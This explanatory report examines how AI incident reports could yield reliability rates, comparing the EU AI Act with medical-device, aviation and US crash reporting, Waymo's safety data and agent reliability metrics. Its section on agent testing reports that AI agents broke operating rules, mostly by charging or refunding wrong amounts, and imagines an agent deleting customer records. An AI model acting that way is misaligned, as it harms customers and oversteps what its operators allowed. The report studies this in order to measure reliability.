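- In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures in a production service into four root causes. When they relabelled 31 of the 156 incidents, kappa was 0.89.
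- For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer classified 20 incidents and agreed on every one.

A likely reason for the difference is that news stories describe the harm in detail but rarely explain the fault, whereas engineers can look at internal records. The perfect score in *Evaluation Blindness* fits this explanation less well, since some of its cases, such as invented legal citations, are publicly known. But the sample was small, and the engineer worked from prepared descriptions, which may have made the causes clearer than press articles would.

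*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a 2026 study of security risks, had three language models vote on the category of 6,639 incidents. The 342 cases from the AIAAIC read like journalism, and the study treats its measurements for the harms they describe as weaker than those for security problems.

Agreement between a model and a person can also overstate the model's accuracy. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified how organisations responded to incidents. Two annotators' labels overlapped by 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a language model's labels overlapped with theirs by 0.76 and 0.81. A model can score this well when its labels fall between those of two people who disagree, so the scores don't show that its labels are right.

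The Commission's draft list of serious injuries might make severity easier to judge than it was in the MIT pilot, but the Commission's "large scale" test for rights infringements probably wouldn't.

### How many recorded incidents would EU law cover?

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies incidents with a language model, roughly estimates that 35% of the AIID's incidents fall in the EU's high-risk category and another 3% in the banned one. About half of the recorded incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and most of those systems would presumably fall outside the high-risk rules.

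These figures describe the type of system, not the harm, so they don't give the number of serious incidents as Article 3(49) defines them. That definition covers any AI system. A suicide to which a chatbot contributed could meet it, although a general chatbot isn't normally high-risk and its provider would have no duty under Article 73. (If the underlying model has systemic risk, the model's provider might have to report under Article 55.)

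The share of incidents that would lead to Article 73 reports is probably well below 35%. Some of the incidents in high-risk areas were near misses or caused only minor harm, and many happened outside the EU. Injuries from medical devices would go to another reporting system, and most cases involving vehicles would fall under vehicle law. Language models also did worst on the risk-level label in the pilot, so the 35% figure is itself uncertain.

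### What would compulsory reports fix?

The clearest improvement under the AI Act would be less dependence on journalists. A provider has to report a serious incident whether or not it is newsworthy, so a biased credit-scoring system in Latvia has the same legal status as a chatbot scandal in California. The data would also exclude the general articles that inflated the OECD's chatbot count.

Compulsory reports would not provide data on exposure, meaning how much a system is used, which the Commission's draft form leaves out. For example, better incident data would have helped answer the face-recognition question, but analysts would still have needed to know how many searches the police had made.

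Detection would also remain uneven. If outsiders find most incidents, as in the sample Mumtaz and colleagues studied, reports will be most complete where customers, journalists and researchers are already looking.

Official files would be worse in some respects than the public collections, which include near misses and scams and are open to anyone. Journalists can also publish cases that the company involved would rather not discuss.

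The press collections will therefore still be useful after the EU duties start, partly as a check on whether providers report what they should. An authority could take every European hiring-tool incident in the AIID that meets the legal definition and count how many appear in its own files. If only a third did, providers would be missing or withholding many cases. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and direct submissions to its monitor. This would make the monitor more complete but less suitable for this check, because some of its cases would then come from the authorities.

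## How have medicine, aviation and road transport turned reports into rates?

Compulsory incident reporting is much older in medicine and aviation than in AI, and companies in the US have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. All three industries have produced usable rates in some areas, but rarely from the reports alone.

### Medical devices and the duty to report a trend

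Manufacturers of medical devices in the EU must report serious incidents, much as AI providers will under Article 73. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation adds trend reporting, which covers non-serious incidents and expected side effects. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks and the incidents have led or may lead to unacceptable risks to people's health or safety.

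A parallel regulation covers laboratory tests and similar diagnostics. Its trend-reporting duty extends to expected erroneous results, according to the European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*. *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) gives the device's stated performance as the benchmark. This is close to a reliability metric because a wrong result counts even if it harms nobody.

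Suppose a company sells software that marks suspicious areas on chest scans. Its technical documentation gives an expected rate of 2 non-serious incidents per 10,000 scans, such as false alarms that lead to a needless second scan. Its surveillance plan sets an observation period of three months, names the statistical test, and explains how staff will handle the incidents. In the next quarter, hospitals use the software on 200,000 scans, so the company expects 40 incidents, but it records 58. If the true rate were still 2 per 10,000, chance would produce 58 or more in fewer than 1% of quarters. The company must therefore file a trend report if the increase matters for the risk to patients. The national authority can then make its own assessment and order the company to act.

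The company needs to know roughly how many scans the software has read to do this calculation, so the duty gives manufacturers a reason to measure exposure. Comparing each quarter with a fixed expected frequency also catches slow deterioration, which the credit-scoring firm's monthly limit would have missed.

The manufacturer chooses the baseline, the test and the period, which is the weak point. If the company had stated an expected frequency of 3 per 10,000, it would have expected 60 incidents, and 58 would have looked normal. A company that tests every month at the usual 5% level will get at least one false alarm in nearly half of years, while one that tests once a year will notice real problems late. Under-reporting can also hide an increase. If the baseline comes from a clinical trial in which researchers recorded everything, and hospitals later report only a third of incidents, the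 true rate could triple before the count exceeded the expected number.

A trend report therefore shows that a device is doing worse than its maker expected, but not which of two devices is safer, because their makers may count different events.

The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 88. A provider may set an expected error rate in its monitoring plan, but it doesn't have to tell the authority when minor incidents become significantly more frequent, unless the increase triggers another duty, such as correcting a system that no longer complies. The proposal by Gomez and colleagues to escalate changes in error rates would come close to trend reporting. AI that is a medical device already falls under Article 88, so the maker of a scan reader has to watch for a rise in false alarms and report it, but the maker of a CV-sorting tool doesn't have to report a similar rise.

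### What the FDA's database shows about AI devices

In the US, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. The last group includes near misses, which Article 73 leaves out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes these reports in its MAUDE database, along with voluntary ones from doctors and patients.

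Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 devices with AI functions. That is little more than one report per device, and the reports are very unevenly spread. A system that identifies bacteria and a home glucose monitor together account for 594 of them, or 63%. (Babic and colleagues also put the share from fewer than five devices at over 98%. This can't be right if their own table is, since the four largest product categories in it make up only 82%.)

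These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that their makers may simply be more diligent about reporting, and there are no figures for how often people use each device. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. The only two deaths in the sample also involved that product, but neither report gave any reason to think that the device was the cause. MAUDE collects reports of *suspected* device problems, as *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* notes, so an entry isn't proof that the device was at fault.

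Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the event's location, 32% had no date, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because an AI tool that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

Some of the most important faults would not appear in the database even if everyone filled in the form perfectly. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of the disease may still be healthy. Someone can spot the error only by comparing all 100 predictions with the outcomes. They therefore propose that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly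 updates on performance and on changes in training data or conditions of use.

Nobody knows what share of incidents reaches MAUDE. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, a study of FDA records, concludes that the database cannot be used to find how common any type of event is, because events may be under-reported. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a device has no problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for problems with 903 AI devices. They found none for 826 of the devices, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study.

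Reports still have some value as a warning. Manufacturers recalled 8 of the 16 devices (50%) that appeared in both sources, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. But part of this link is automatic, because a European safety notice may announce the same corrective action as the recall.

### Aviation: reports for finding hazards, accidents for rates

EU aviation law requires reports of many events that harm nobody. Under *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), pilots, engineers, air-traffic controllers and other front-line staff must report occurrences that pose a significant risk to safety, generally within 72 hours. A separate regulation lists these events, which include near-collisions. Staff can report anything else voluntarily. According to the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, national authorities pass the reports to a European Central Repository, which lets countries share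 information.

The authorities must use a standard data format and a shared taxonomy, so an analyst can retrieve all reports of bird strikes during take-off without reading thousands of descriptions in different languages.

The EU has also added a common risk-classification scheme, set out in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022). An analyst rates the worst accident that the occurrence could plausibly have led to, then uses the safety barriers that still held to judge how close that accident came to happening. A near miss in which only luck kept two full airliners apart scores far worse than an accident in which a baggage cart breaks a worker's wrist. Under a definition like the AI Act's, only the broken wrist could count as a serious incident.

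People who report their own mistakes need some assurance that they won't suffer for it. The Regulation protects them under a principle called "just culture". Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes they report, and authorities may not record reporters' names in the national database. The protection does not cover wilful violations or gross negligence. In a review five years after the Regulation entered into force, the European Commission credited it with making reports more frequent and more complete, but found that just culture had been difficult to put into practice.

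Exposure is easy to find in aviation because airlines and air-traffic control already record flights and flight hours for maintenance, scheduling and charges. Analysts divide accidents by either flights or flight hours, and the two rates can rank airlines differently. Suppose one airline flies one-hour routes, another flies ten-hour routes, and each has one accident per 100,000 flights. Their rates per flight are equal, but the long-haul airline's rate per hour is a tenth of the other's. The rate per flight is usually the fairer comparison because take-off and landing are the riskiest parts of a flight.

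Airline accident rates are fairly trustworthy because crashes are very hard to hide, but they are too imprecise to judge a single airline. At a rate of 2 accidents per million flights, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would have one accident every two and a half years on average, so a few years without one would be only weak evidence that it was safer than others.

Reports of minor occurrences are much more common, but a rise in their number may only mean that people are more willing to report, as in English hospitals. The Commission counted the increase as a success of the Regulation. In practice, the reports mainly help aviation authorities find hazards, while accidents provide more reliable rates.

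Individual reports stay confidential, but each member state must publish a safety review at least once a year, with anonymised totals and trends. The AI Act has no such requirement for incident reports.

### The American crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it constantly.

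The current rules come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June. They cover crashes on public roads in which the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
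| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

A company must report as soon as it learns of an alleged crash, even from a news story and even if it has not verified the facts. This leaves much less room for judgement than the AI Act's test of a reasonably likely causal link. Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 a day per violation.

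NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, although Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recalled speculation that the new administration would repeal it. The amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold, ended most duplicate reports by different companies, and dropped the monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. The threshold excluded many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. Reports from 2024 and 2025 therefore followed partly different rules, and the new threshold may explain a small part of the fall in crashes per mile that Mengesha and colleagues found between those years.

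The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. When NHTSA sought to renew its approval for collecting the data, some commenters asked it to add mileage and near misses. NHTSA declined to add either in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can still ask for a company's mileage during an investigation.

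NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems. These figures can't show which technology is safer, because far more cars have Level 2 systems and nobody has to report how many miles those cars travel with the systems switched on. NHTSA plans to turn the order that requires these reports into a permanent regulation. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, an earlier version of that plan might have required reporting of fleet sizes and miles travelled.

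The order also helps show how much work wider reporting would involve, a concern critics raise about similar duties for AI. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that 110 companies will spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting, or roughly 175 hours each. That seems modest for a scheme that covers minor damage as well as deaths. However, a crash is a discrete physical event, and establishing whether a hiring tool has discriminated would usually take far more than two hours.

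NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold only three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative. But an analyst would need the first two to compare software versions or driving conditions.

### How Waymo built a comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the mileage that the order leaves out. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had been in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault, or 0.67 per million miles. That is 82% lower than the estimated rate for human drivers, 3.77 per million miles.

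The crash reports give Waymo's side of this comparison. The human side took several steps:

1. Waymo started with crashes recorded by police in the counties where it operates, and with public estimates of the miles driven there. It kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis used, which excluded freeways.
2. It counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and the mileage estimates cover all of them. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so counting crashes would have made human drivers look over 40% safer than they are.
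3. It raised the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
4. It gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, since busy districts tend to have more crashes.

The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest step to question, because the 32% figure is a national estimate that may not fit these cities. The main result doesn't depend on it, however. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction still about 74%. Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and that comparison uses no such correction.

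The overall figure does depend on the mix of cities.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

If Waymo expanded mainly in Los Angeles, the overall reduction would shrink even if its taxis performed as well as before in every city. The reduction also varies by type of crash. It is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

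The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so the result doesn't show that Waymo is 82% safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo defends the benchmark on the grounds that it wants to measure the effect on actual traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addresses the point about old cars by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models. It found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims across 25 million miles.

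Two other differences are harder to assess. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's taxis also sometimes drive with nobody inside, which should lower their injury rate somewhat but wouldn't affect the airbag figures.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths. Its rate also pools every software version since the start of driverless service, so it describes their average and is weaker evidence about the next version.

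Opinions of Waymo's data outside the company are mixed. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026), which covers earlier figures, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. In a statement that Waymo displays with its results, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, praised the company for publishing detailed crash and mileage data and urged others to do the same. His institute and Consumer Reports (2026) were among those who commented to NHTSA on the public crash data. Commenters' concerns included confidentiality and whether anyone can verify the reports. NHTSA rejected mandatory independent verification, but it uses police records, news stories and consumer complaints to look for missing reports.

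A large reduction in injury crashes on ordinary city streets seems well supported, even though Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file or face fines, and anyone can download the data and redo the calculation. The analysis doesn't cover other companies' vehicles, and a company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage.

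### Do AI systems meet the conditions that made these rates possible?

Measured exposure is the easiest condition for AI systems to meet, because software can count its own uses. But when customers run the software on their own computers, the vendor may know only how many licences it has sold, just as a device maker may know how many monitors it has shipped but not how often patients use them. A regulator can also collect thousands of reports a year without asking for exposure data, as the American order shows.

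Waymo's comparison also needed a narrow task that humans already perform, with a public record of how often they fail. Some medical AI comes close, since a hospital can compare an AI that reads scans with its radiologists and check both against later diagnoses. Hiring is much harder because nobody records how often human recruiters wrongly reject people, so even a precise error rate for a hiring tool would not show whether it was better than the recruiters it replaced. A single rate for a general-purpose model would mean little, but its provider could publish rates for narrow uses, as Waymo did when it left freeways out.

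A common taxonomy helps only if its categories fit the faults. The FDA's categories of malfunction, injury and death are standard across the US, but none of them fits a tool that is wrong only on average. The AI Act's draft reporting form would have a similar gap because it has no categories for causes. Even a simple classification needs checking. NHTSA found that companies had reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and it is working with them to correct the data.

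Protected reporting matters most for events that only one person knows about. A pilot who misreads an instrument and recovers may be the only witness, so aviation depends on that pilot's willingness to report it. Waymo's cars record their own crashes, and American crash reporting relies on fines rather than immunity. AI systems produce both kinds of event. Logs can reveal a sudden change in a credit scorer's refusals even if nobody reports it. But if a doctor approves a wrong reading without opening the scan, and a colleague catches the error, the hospital may never find out unless the doctor feels safe reporting it. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which is different from protecting a doctor who reports a mistake.

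Automated vehicles and AI systems that read medical scans come closest to meeting all four conditions, but most reports about them will go to other authorities under other laws. Article 73 covers every kind of serious harm from hiring tools. Their uses are easy to count, but there is no human benchmark and no reliable record of which applicants were wrongly rejected.

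## Which common metrics have been proposed for AI systems in use?

The EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state how accurate it is and which metrics the provider used, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The system must also be robust (able to cope with errors and faults) and perform consistently throughout its life, but the provider doesn't have to declare a figure for either. The duty to declare accuracy takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* notes.

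Each provider chooses its own metric, which makes providers' figures hard to compare. Suppose one provider declares that its tool classifies 99% of scans correctly, and another that its tool finds 94% of tumours. If 1 scan in 100 shows a tumour, a tool that marked every scan as clear would also be right 99% of the time. A hospital couldn't tell from these two figures which product to buy.

Article 15 partly addresses this problem. The Commission must "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", together with bodies such as metrology (measurement) institutes. This duty is weak and has no deadline. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the article's legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to inform such benchmarks.

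Most of the visible work has been on technical standards. These are voluntary, but a provider who follows a standard that the Commission has accepted and listed in the Official Journal is presumed to comply (the European Commission's *General FAQ*). The standard on accuracy is at an early stage. In May 2025, a project of DIN, the German standards body, covered accuracy and robustness in a single document (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*). On 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply, DIN began separate projects on accuracy and robustness. The European bodies could still finish in time, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on AI Act standards that do well in the consultation. Comments from that consultation can then be addressed only in the next version.

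Even a finished accuracy standard may not settle which metric to use. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. It could require vendors to justify their choice of metric, but it could hardly set the same metric for detecting tumours and screening job applications.

More specific standards might make metrics easier to compare. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists projects on evaluating computer vision, evaluating language systems, and measuring the performance of tools that classify or recommend. All were still in development in July 2026. Tools that detect tumours in medical scans, for example, could be compared if every vendor reported the share of tumours its tool found and tested it on similar scans.

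Deployers could also check a declared figure against actual use. Vendors have a commercial reason to declare a high figure, but the Commission's draft guidance treats a system that falls short of its documented performance as having malfunctioned, which gives them a legal reason to keep the figure modest.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

The main international proposal standardises incident reports but does not cover incident rates. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a format that any country could adopt and anyone could fill in. They collected 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its incident monitor, its portal on product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others, for a total of 29.

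Seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The European Commission aims to align its own reporting with this framework "wherever possible", but so far the alignment is loose. The Commission's draft form has clear fields for the description, the reporter and the type of harm. It covers the system's role only as part of a free-text answer, whereas the OECD offers categories such as direct cause, contributing factor, over-reliance and human error. The draft form has no field for a title or supporting material, and nothing like the OECD's severity scale, which runs from hazard to disaster.

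In other respects the EU form is better for statistics. It has fields for the date, the country, and the system's name and version. These are all optional in the OECD framework, so an analyst might be unable to assign even a complete report to a year or a product. The EU form also separates the date of the incident from the date of its detection, while the OECD framework has only the date of first known occurrence.

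Like the EU form, the OECD framework has no field for the amount of use. The closest item is its optional "breadth of deployment", which has four levels, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. A hiring tool with 100 customers in two countries could get the same top level as one with 100,000.

Most EU reports would be easy to convert to the OECD format. Every EU report is at least a "serious incident" on the severity scale, and a reader could choose the causal category from the description. The converted reports would help compare types of harm across countries, but not rates. ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard on the data elements of AI incident reports, was in development in July and could bring the two formats closer.

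### Few other countries require reports

A common format achieves little if hardly anyone has to use it. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on reporting serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China. Of their 105 records, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 78 are confirmed absences of a rule. (A jurisdiction can have several records, so these are not counts of countries.)

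Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty of any kind: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany are covered only by the EU's duty, so half of the sample has no duty of its own.

Most of the 27 provisions are also weak. Nine apply to providers, and only three of those, all in the AI Act, are binding and in force. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in the AI Act, and the third is in a Brazilian resolution that requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

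Several countries collect AI incident reports through channels built for other purposes. For example, South Korea's guidelines use the financial supervisor's existing system, and India's use cyber-incident reporting. These channels usually keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may not be reportable. Analysts may also be unable to tell which reports involve AI.

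Israel partly avoids this. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion, which keeps those cases identifiable. The EU could similarly add an AI tick-box to the forms for DORA and NIS2, its laws on IT risks in finance and on cybersecurity. That would recover some of the incidents that Article 73 leaves to other laws.

Schwab and colleagues also found no rule requiring anyone to combine reports across providers. If the same failure appeared in five companies' models, each company would report only its own part. Their survey probably understates how much reporting exists, because it leaves out narrower AI such as software in medical devices. But a European incident rate for general-purpose models would currently have no foreign equivalent among these jurisdictions.

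### What researchers would have providers record

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) proposed a standard set of components for compulsory reports: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Much of the technical data would come from the developer, including model cards, which summarise how a company built and tested a model. Dixon and Frase would add voluntary reports and reports from citizens, with the same components. Schwab and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hoffman and Frase, from the same research centre, as recommending that governments make the reporting format mandatory. Uniform components would let an analyst sort incidents by cause and harm.

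Sidhu and colleagues come closer to proposing a metric. Their monitoring guidelines would have each provider set a target for its mean time to detection, the average time between the start of an incident and its discovery. The provider would also decide in advance how to respond if it misses the target, for example with an external audit. It would count false alarms and missed incidents, log the model version behind each output, and record when a harm appeared, grew and ended. The guideline that monitoring should match a system's risk draws on Article 72 and on NIST's voluntary 2023 framework.

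Time to detection is appealing because it doesn't require knowing how much people use the system, but the mean can rise when a provider gets better at finding faults. Suppose a provider found four incidents after 2, 5, 9 and 40 days, for a mean of 14 days. It then searches its old logs more thoroughly and discovers a fault that began 600 days ago, which raises the mean to 131 days. The median rises only from 7 to 9 days, so it would be a fairer figure to publish, though neither figure includes incidents that nobody has found.

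Sidhu and colleagues also drafted a reporting template that would fix several weaknesses of the EU form. One number links the initial, follow-up and final reports on an incident. Reporters mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. The template has separate fields for affected users and affected non-users, so the vendor of a discriminatory CV-sorting tool could enter both 41 employers and 3,000 applicants instead of choosing between them. It also defines an incident's end date as the day the system returned to normal, whereas the end date on the EU form could mean either that or the day the harm stopped. The template's sections on the system and its impact still have no field for how much the system was used.

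Providers do not yet record all this uniformly. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The frameworks varied substantially in scope and detail, and companies may do more than they publish.

### Measuring how reliably AI agents work

Serious-incident reports reveal unreliability only after it has caused harm. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability directly by testing AI agents. They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to divide reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics that each run from 0 to 1.

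| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same | Several runs of each task |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase a request, relative to normal accuracy | Runs with deliberate disturbances |
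| Predictability | Whether an agent that is 80% confident succeeds 80% of the time, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds | The agent's stated confidence and the right answers |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how bad the violations are | A full record of its actions and someone to judge them |

The metric for consistent outcomes shows how reliability differs from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always succeeds at six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four, while another succeeds in three of five attempts at every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.04. A company could give the first agent the six tasks it can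 do, but staff would have to check all of the second agent's work.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits medium violations in 10% of tasks scores 0.95, while one that commits serious violations in 1% of tasks scores higher, at 0.99, even if each violation means deleting a customer's records. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. It adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

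Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test, GAIA, consisted of 165 research and file-handling tasks. The other, τ-bench, simulated customer service for an airline. They ran each agent five times on every task, then tested it with rephrased instructions, altered data formats and deliberately induced tool failures.

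Over those two years of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. All the models often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

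The tests cover only two kinds of work, with one software setup for each, and don't include models released since mid-2026. A language model judged the safety violations. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. On the full set, the agents looked less predictable, partly because errors in the answer key made some confident, correct answers count as wrong. A provider that monitors a system in use has the same problem if its records of the right answers contain mistakes.

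Some of these metrics could come from ordinary use. A provider could compare an agent's confidence with the outcome wherever it learns the outcome, or look at how tasks went when a tool failed. Consistency is harder to measure because customers rarely submit an identical task five times. The provider would have to replay logged tasks in a test environment so that the agent can't, for example, issue a real refund twice.

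### Which metrics could the EU duties supply?

The table compares six candidate metrics with the data the EU duties would generate. The reports column assumes that the Commission keeps its draft reporting form. The monitoring column describes what a provider could supply if its monitoring plan included it, since Article 72 doesn't prescribe any of these metrics.

| Metric | Article 73 reports | Article 72 monitoring data |
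|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per unit of use | Only the number of incidents | The amount of use, from logs |
| Severity-weighted harm per unit of use | The type of harm, but no severity scale | Usage, and those harms the provider can see |
| Time to detection | Yes, for serious incidents | Yes, for other faults too |
| Time to correction | Partly, because the meaning of the end date is unclear | Yes, if the provider records when it fixed the fault |
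| Recurrence after a fix | Only if the fault causes serious harm again and someone links the reports | Yes, if logs identify versions and causes |
| Drift from declared accuracy | No | Yes, where the provider learns the right answers |

Neither source would supply the weights for severity-weighted harm, and authorities would need both sources to calculate a plain incident rate.

Time to detection is the only one of the six metrics that could be calculated from the reports alone. Like time to correction and recurrence, it measures how well a provider handles failures, not how often they happen. A provider could have frequent incidents and fix them all within a day. These metrics are still useful to a buyer or regulator. For example, if a provider fixes 60 faults and 12 return within six months, its repairs fail 20% of the time, which suggests that it is treating symptoms instead of causes.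 Recurrence also depends on use, since a fault has more chances to return in a busy system.

Drift from declared accuracy comes closest to a true reliability metric, and it needs no incident reports. Suppose the vendor of a scan-reading tool declares in its instructions that the tool finds 94% of tumours. If it finds 91 of the next 100 confirmed tumours, the shortfall could easily be chance, because a tool that really finds 94% would find 91 or fewer about 15% of the time. If it finds 910 of 1,000, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The check works only for tumours that someone eventually confirms, so a hospital that never follows up on scans the tool marked as clear would overstate its accuracy. The hospital would also need to use the vendor's definition of accuracy.

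### Would publishing a rate make companies report less?

A vendor that reports only some of its incidents gets a lower published rate than an equally safe vendor that reports them all. The candid vendor may lose customers to its rival, and has a good reason to report fewer incidents in future. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that companies could improve their scores on the group's own metrics without fixing the underlying faults, which would give users a false sense of security.

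One option is to publish rates for a whole sector, such as hiring tools, without naming vendors. Each vendor then gains much less by not reporting, but buyers can't use the figures to choose a product.

Another is to separate reporting from punishment. Schwab and colleagues found that India was the only jurisdiction in their survey to do this deliberately. Its guidelines propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and an advisory committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach". Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat this as a question of institutional design. They studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that any such system involves:

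- its policy goal
- who reports, and to whom
- which types of incident count
- whether harm must already have occurred
- how the government enforces reporting
- whether reporters stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

Two countries could use the same form and still get very different numbers if one sends reports to a regulator that can issue fines and the other to an agency that can't. Under Article 73, the authority that receives a report can also restrict the product. A separate voluntary channel for minor incidents could be added, but it wouldn't remove the fear of reporting serious ones.

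A third reply is to rely less on reports. Logs record many events whether or not anyone wants to disclose them, and an authority could check a sample against what the provider published. This would work for drift and amount of use, but less well for time to detection, because a provider that dates an incident from the day it noticed the problem can claim to have found it at once.

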